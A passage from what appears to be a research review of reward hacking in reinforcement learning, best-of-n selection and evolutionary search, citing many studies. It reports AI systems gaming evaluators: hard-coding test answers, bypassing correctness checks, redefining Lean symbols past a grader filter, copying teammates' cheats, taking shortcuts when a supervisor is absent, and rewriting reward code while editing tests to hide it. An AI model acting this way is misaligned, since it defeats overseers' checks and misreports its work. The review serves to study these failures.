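Here x_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, and φ turns an observation into a shorter description. The reward is large when the prediction is poor, which usually means that the agent has spent little time in that part of the environment. As the predictor learns, familiar places stop paying. Agents trained on this reward alone, with no access to the score, learned to play many Atari games and got through several levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

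Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. With the curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. No predictor can learn which channel comes next, so changing channels keeps earning the bonus indefinitely. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

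The curiosity bonus is meant to measure how unfamiliar a place is, but an agent can earn it by changing channels without going anywhere new, which fits the definition of an evaluator exploit. Some of the agents in the maze had a partial defence, a version of φ trained to keep only what the agent's actions affect. This filters out a television that flickers by itself, but not one whose channel the agent can change.

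Other researchers have changed what the bonus measures. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) trains a network to imitate a fixed, randomly initialized network and uses the imitation error as the bonus, so the trained network always has a definite answer to learn. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate noise from novelty before calculating the reward.

Language models can also exploit a diversity reward by generating random text. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned reward for answering school mathematics problems correctly and for making its responses different from one another. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by how closely the response matched the prompt, the model switched to random text that was superficially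 related to the question. The problem didn't arise when a reward model judged the whole response.

Two other methods limit the bonus in advance. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards diversity only when the answer is correct. This removes the incentive to produce varied nonsense, but "correct" can only mean that the evaluator accepted the answer. If most accepted programs solve the task as intended, a new exploit would receive more reward than they do, because it is both accepted and unusual. In the worked case, the exploit would move from the rows with no extra reward to the rows with some, at least until it became common.

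### Entropy collapse in language models

Without any such measures, the entropy of a language model tends to fall quickly during reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Validation performance R followed the entropy H closely:

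R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. They note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or training data.

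They also worked out why entropy falls. Under the natural gradient, the change in entropy from one update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y))

where η is the step size and A is the advantage. If the outputs that earn the most are already the most likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In their experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout training. A rare output with a high advantage has the opposite effect and raises entropy. In the two-output case from the previous section, entropy would rise until the exploit made up half of all outputs and only then fall. A developer who watched for falling entropy could therefore miss most of an exploit's growth.

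Standard remedies for entropy collapse worked poorly. Cui and colleagues found that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. Citing earlier experiments, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse.

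*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes a different part of the algorithm, the limit on how much a token's probability can change. Many systems reuse each batch of rollouts for several updates. To keep those updates small, they stop reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%. A token that starts at 1% can then rise only to 1.2% before the next batch. The limit has no effect on a token that starts at 90%, because 20% growth would take it to 108%. *DAPO* raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. This kept entropy higher and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 36% to 38%. All of *DAPO*'s changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the limit on increases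 lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it.

The higher limit lets rare tokens become common faster, including any that begin an exploit. If the probability of such a token rose by the maximum with every batch, it would take 47 batches to go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 under the old limit, and 35 under the new one.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, mostly those that are both likely and well rewarded. The better version of their method raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 6.4 points over ordinary GRPO. They did not measure exploits, but much like the entropy bonus in the worked case, the method should do little to slow an exploit while it is rare and should resist it once it is common.

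### Does training reach outputs that the base policy practically never produces?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing outputs more frequent, a developer could in principle find a run's future exploits by sampling the base policy. Researchers have studied whether it only makes existing correct answers more frequent by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

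*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

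Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. More exploration improved pass@k only slightly, whether it came from training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 or from sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to match the base model's entropy. The base model still scored higher in both tests.

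This happens partly because training can push success rates towards the extremes, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 95% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 47.5%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

By contrast, ProRL (2025) trained for much longer and reported that the trained model stayed ahead of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theorem that covers both results. The base model must overtake the trained model at some k if training lowers the success rate on hard problems that the base model solves only occasionally, but it need not if training leaves those problems unharmed.

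Other work from 2026 also finds that whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve depends on the training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, including some on a held-out benchmark, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still argues that, without some outside source of exploration, training mainly reweights what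 the model already samples.

If the first view is right, a developer could audit for exploits before training by sampling the base policy hundreds of times per prompt and inspecting what the evaluator accepts. This should reveal most of the exploits that training might amplify. If the second view is right, new exploits can become reachable partway through a run, and the developer would have to repeat the audit on later checkpoints. The evidence favours repeating it. A base model could fail a problem 256 times and still have a success rate of about 1%, so some of the "new" solutions may have been rare rather than absent, but an audit can miss a rare exploit in the same way.

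The loss of coverage matters too, because an exploit has no competition on a problem where training has driven honest solutions to zero.

### Experiments that vary exploration

The most direct evidence comes from *SimHack*, which recorded 325 training runs of two small Qwen models on programming problems. In one version of the task, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it, and a model could pass by writing its own. The runs used 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt, and hacking could become dominant sooner with more rollouts. *SimHack* attributes this to the policy having more chances to discover a rare hack. But more rollouts also strengthen the update from a lone success, which gets an advantage of about 3.9 among 16 rollouts and 7.9 among 64, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from discovery.

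The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Putting easy problems first, a common way to help models learn, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. This may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when honest solutions offer hacks little competition. Four orders chosen with the help of *SimHack*'s simulator delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, and accuracy without hacking was slightly higher.

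Exploits also differ in how much exploration they require. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied evaluators with known biases. Hacking began as early as step 68 for one bias and as late as step 478 for another. It tended to start later when the feature the evaluator favored was less related to real success at the task, because ordinary progress was less likely to lead the policy to that feature.

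There is some evidence that policies can collapse onto a single exploit. One model in *Countdown-Code* had been fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning. When it hacked, it always made the checking function return "True". It hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token, but 85.0% when sampled at a temperature of 1. A model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone used more varied methods, and temperature had little effect on how often it hacked. Both models were tested after training, so these results don't show what a higher temperature during training would have done.

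In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested an entropy bonus on Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained to move around small grids drawn in text. In one game, *Boat Race*, an agent earns points for crossing arrows and is supposed to complete laps, but it can step back and forth over a single arrow instead. The larger models settled at about 22 points this way, although completing laps would have earned about 50. In another game, *Absent Supervisor*, taking a shortcut is penalized only while a supervisor is present, and the agents learned to take the shortcut.

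An entropy coefficient of 0.01 eliminated neither exploit, and 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. A prompt that encouraged the agent to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut in *Absent Supervisor* but didn't prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the entropy bonus varies individual tokens, whereas finding the safe route requires the agent to follow a different plan for many steps.

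In these games the exploit was easy to find and the intended behaviour was rare, the opposite of the median task. Better exploration could have helped in *Boat Race*, where laps earn more than the exploit, but would be less likely to help in *Absent Supervisor*, where the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is absent. No published experiment appears to start with a rare exploit, train with and without an entropy bonus, and compare how often the policy ends up using the exploit.

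## How do best-of-n selection and inference-time search reach evaluator flaws?

An exploit can reach users without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n outputs for one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If one of the outputs exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores highest, the user receives that output. The weights don't change, so selecting an exploit doesn't make the model more likely to produce one on the next prompt.

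### What selection does to a rare output

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n samples contains it. If the base policy produces an output with probability p, the chance that it appears among the n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. An exploit with probability 1 in 10,000 appears among 1,000 samples about 9.5% of the time, and among 10,000 samples about 63% of the time.

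What happens next depends on the scores. In the median task, honest solutions made up 20% of outputs, and they earned the same reward as the exploit. If selection breaks ties at random, it returns the exploit about once in 2,000 times, however large n is. But suppose the evaluator also gives a little extra credit for short programs, and the exploit is shorter. It then wins whenever it appears:

| Number of attempts (n) | Selection returns the exploit | Selection returns an honest solution |
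|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 89.2% |
| 35 | 0.35% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

The last column is 0.9999^n − 0.7999^n, the chance that no attempt is an exploit minus the chance that every attempt fails. Up to about 35 attempts, extra samples mainly help by making at least one honest solution more likely. Beyond that, an honest solution is almost certain to be present, and extra samples mainly make an exploit more likely. The value in the last column still stays above that for a single attempt until n reaches about 16,000.

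Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a policy by the KL divergence from the base policy. This is the average, over the selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and its unit is the nat. Since no probability grows more than n-fold, best-of-n can't move the policy by more than ln n nats. The usual formula is slightly lower:

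KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts has density nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 attempts must all land below it. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nu^(n−1)) for the best of n attempts, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n.

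Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the good output's probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is nearly right when every output is so improbable that n samples almost never contain the same one twice. It also overstates the divergence when outputs tie in score. In the table's example, where all honest solutions get one score and all failures another, the true value at n = 1,000 is about 2.0 nats.

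Because ln n grows slowly, best-of-n can't move far from the base policy. A shift of 50 nats would take more than 10²² samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Selection can compound in the same way if developers repeatedly fine-tune the model on the selected outputs. With n = 100, an exploit that always wins selection could rise from 1 in 100 million outputs to about 1 in a million after one round and about 1 in 100 after three, provided the model samples it to begin with.

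### The gold and proxy experiment

The rise and fall in the table also occurs with learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true reward with human judges would have been expensive because it takes a very large number of ratings, so they replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward.

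The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and recorded both scores. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

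Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α sets how much the gold score gains from optimization, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its prediction held when they tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits models trained on fixed preference data.

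Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under the same amount of optimization. More training data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. In Rajan's audit of coding tests, by contrast, a stronger model found many more exploits. But Rajan's models had instructions to cheat, whereas these policies only produced samples for a proxy to score, and Gao and colleagues compared just two policy sizes.

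Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is, on average, a gain in the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

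KL divergence also grows at very different rates under the two methods. For best-of-n it grows roughly as ln n, while in reinforcement learning it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed far more KL divergence before its gold score peaked and then fell. Some changes to a policy, such as a new preference between two synonyms, can add KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can add very little and still alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

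A safety limit on KL divergence that worked for one method could therefore be much too loose or too strict for another. Such a limit is also a poor guide to how often a single rare exploit will appear. In the table's case at n = 1,000, selection returned the exploit about 950 times as often as the base policy did, with a KL divergence of only 2 nats.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for individual prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which is correct. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. At n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model evidently has flaws too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the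 experiment can't measure the gap between gold scores and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

A year earlier, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had found the same decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, where answers were either right or wrong. They sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then used these labels to train a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is right. Selecting solutions with a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem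 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find solutions that fool the verifier. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on the same set of problems and proposes more pessimistic scoring as a remedy.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the pattern with a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

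C ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

N is the number of samples, and ε² is the evaluator's average squared error on the base policy's outputs. C measures coverage, or how readily the base policy produces good outputs. If the base policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the ideal policy gives those same solutions every time, C is 20. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good output.

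The second term grows with N because selection can multiply the probability of any output by up to N. The average squared error on the selected outputs can therefore be up to N times what a developer measured on the base policy, and the typical error up to √N times. In the median task, the evaluator is wrong by 1 on one output in 10,000, so ε is 0.01. At N = 1,000, the second term is then 0.32, while the actual loss from returning exploits is 0.095. At N = 10,000, the term reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some evaluators the shortfall itself grows with √N.

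In their experiments, the effect of selection depended heavily on the reward model. They drew 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Selecting with the weakest of four reward models made accuracy on the school mathematics problems 5.6% lower than with no selection, while selecting with the largest made it 13% higher. On harder mathematics problems, one of the better reward models raised accuracy by 42%. A large n is therefore not always harmful, but a developer can't tell from the proxy score alone when it has become harmful. Sriraman and Block (2026) found in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n also remains open to reward hacking when it is judged by how often its outputs win head-to-head comparisons.

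Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders who overestimate an item's value tend to bid the most, so the winner often pays too much. Similarly, the output with the highest proxy score is often one the proxy has overrated. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which the true reward declines.

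The theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" states that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The reward can rise throughout, in which case more samples always help, or it can fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Despite the theorem's title, only one of these four cases fits the paper's definition of hacking.

The theorem seems to need another condition, that the true reward changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises. Without it, a single turning point isn't certain. Suppose that 50% of a model's outputs are failures, 40% are good solutions, 9.9% are exploits that score higher than the good solutions, and 0.1% are excellent solutions that score highest of all. Best-of-n then returns a good or excellent solution 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 99% at n = 5,000, so there are two turning points. A developer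 who sees results getting worse as n grows therefore can't be sure that increasing n further would make them worse.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, it hurt the true reward of the selected responses by about n = 50. With 50 samples, at least one falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time. The proxy would have looked accurate in an ordinary test, because 95% of its scores were exactly right.

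Best-of-n selection can cause the same problem in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A verifier predicted how safe and successful each candidate movement would be. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured movements that the verifier had overrated. Choosing less strictly by score reduced this problem only modestly.

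### Search that builds on earlier scores

Best-of-n draws its samples independently, so the scores of earlier samples don't affect later ones. Other methods use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. Tree search builds an output in stages and extends only the partial outputs that score well. Evolutionary search has a model modify the best programs found so far. In self-refinement, the model revises its own output based on feedback.

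Search methods that select among partial answers can reach much rarer outputs than best-of-n because the gains from each stage multiply. Suppose a tree search builds an answer in six stages and keeps the best of 10 continuations at each stage. Each stage can multiply the probability of the text it keeps by up to 10, so the whole search can multiply the probability of an output by up to a million. The search generates about as much text as 10 complete answers, while best-of-n would need a million complete answers to achieve the same increase.

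An evolutionary search can build an exploit in steps only if the evaluator gives partial versions of it higher scores. In the median task, each stored answer had a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in an attempt, so all three appeared together about once in 125 million attempts. If the evaluator gives partial credit and honest attempts keep failing, the search can keep a program with one stored answer and modify the rest. It then needs roughly 920 attempts on average to find all three, with about 167 for the first, 250 for the second and 500 for the third. With a pass-or-fail score, a program with one or two stored answers scores no higher than a program with none, so the search has no reason to keep it.

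Self-refinement can be even faster because the feedback often includes more than a score. If a test report shows that the program returned 3 when the test expected 2, the model can see which answer to hard-code. A policy-gradient update would use only the fact that the program failed.

In AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind, a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the higher-scoring ones become the basis for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematics problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

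For many of the problems, each program was itself a search method. The evaluator gave it a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best mathematical object it found. One call to the language model could therefore lead to tests of millions of candidates. This makes the search efficient, but it also exposes the evaluator to far more candidates than there are model calls.

Georgiev and colleagues report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only finitely many points when the condition applied to infinitely many. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, while the evaluator checks only the multiples of 1/1,000. The function cos(2,000πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though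 it equals −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. The researchers don't say how many such cases they found.

They also found that a score that changes smoothly sometimes works better than one that jumps. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting the pairs that touched. Smooth scores reward near misses, which helps the search reach valid solutions but could also guide it towards a loophole, as partial credit does.

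A finished construction is a fixed mathematical object, so people can check it again with stricter methods. For one family of constructions, Georgiev and colleagues used other AI systems to write a proof and translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, the mathematician is responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics and for supplying the arguments that turn experiments into theorems.

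*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that used language models and evolutionary search to write fast programs for graphics processors, known as CUDA kernels. The company announced that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code, but outside analysts could not reproduce the gains. Within days, Sakana acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels had pointed out the flaw.

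A search that optimizes for speed is especially likely to select this kind of exploit, because a kernel that skips part of the work usually runs faster than one that does all of it. If the correctness check misses the omission, the faster kernel outranks the complete ones, as the shorter program did in the table. A more reliable evaluator would have rejected the kernel before comparing speeds.

The problem extends beyond one company's system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of runs in which agents built on three frontier models repeatedly revised graphics processor code and other algorithms. It describes reward hacking as a central failure of such systems.

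### Exploits that spread between agents

When agents share their work, one agent's discovery can become the starting point for the others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean. One agent noticed that the grader's filter blocked only four commands. It could use an allowed command to change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, making an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

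*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of spread in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. All models had fixed weights, and most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

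When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

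In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had not seen anyone else do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone who read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record but not the sentence. Describing how the evaluator worked was enough to increase the number of exploits, without any score or example.

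An accepted cheat in the record may both signal to later agents that cheating is allowed and show them how to do it. Permission seems to matter, because the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still cheated, which suggests that they were also learning a method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

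In policy-gradient training, an exploit that the evaluator rejects gets a low score, and the update usually makes it less likely. But in a shared record, a rejected exploit is still a worked example that later agents can copy. A better evaluator would therefore not be enough to stop exploits from spreading if the record kept the rejected work.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

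The effect lasted mainly while the agents could see what had happened. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

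No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so exploits didn't have to compete with passing honest solutions, as on the hardest tasks in reinforcement learning. Vaid also supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates therefore don't show how often exploits would arise and spread in ordinary teams of agents, where most problems have an honest solution that passes.

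## What exploits have reinforcement learning runs found in practice?

A policy can sample an exploit by chance, work up to it through behaviours that each earn some reward, or have learned it already from earlier training text. The route matters to a developer who samples the base policy to look for exploits, because sampling can find one learned from earlier text but not one that becomes likely only after weeks of rewarded steps. Published cases seldom include the exploit's rate before reinforcement learning, so the route often has to be inferred.

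### Games and simulations

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players. It probably learned to circle in small steps, because each target gives points separately and even a clumsy turn that hits one is rewarded. How often the agent circled before training is unknown.

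In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers received the opposite reward. The agents got no reward for touching the boxes and ramps around them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

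After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to "surf", although the researchers had expected no further strategies. A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

An untrained policy would almost never produce that sequence by chance. But by the time surfing appeared, the seekers had long been earning reward for using ramps, which makes up much of the sequence. The amount of sampling also mattered, since training never converged when Baker and colleagues cut the batch size to a quarter of the default or less.

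A surfing seeker does see the hiders, so the score is correct and the flaw is in the simulated physics. Another trick from the same project is closer to an evaluator exploit. The trade site Packt Hub reports that when the game had no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The published version deducts 10 points for going too far outside the area.

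In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*) and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward. For five of the nine, optimizing the flawed reward lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came abruptly once the networks passed a certain size.

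In one of the abrupt cases, a car had to join a motorway. The true reward was higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, whereas larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The average speed then rose because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, even though the stopped car made no progress.

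Each network had its own training run, so this jump is different from the sudden rise of an exploit within one run. A trial with a small model can therefore look safe even if a larger model would exploit the same reward. Longer training in *Riverraid*, finer control over the car and more accurate infection data in the pandemic simulation also lowered the true reward, in some cases only a little.

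Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded the *Riverraid* plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. They seem to have found the bug by chance, but it is unknown how often an untrained network would trigger it.

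### From small exploits to larger ones

The seekers' progress from ramps to surfing suggests that training on mild exploits could enable worse ones. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using a series of tasks with flawed rewards. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, the model had access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The researchers used this task only to test models trained on the others.

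A model trained only to be helpful never changed the reward code in 100,000 attempts. After training on the whole series of earlier tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 1 in 730, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. Zero in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, so these figures suggest that the earlier tasks made tampering at least about 45 times as likely.

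A successful tampering rate of 1 in 730 would be high enough for training to reinforce the behavior, even if it seemed negligible in a finished product. If the final task had been part of training, a step with 64,000 rollouts on it would have included about 88 successful cases. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. However, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers had arranged them so that each exploit resembled the next.

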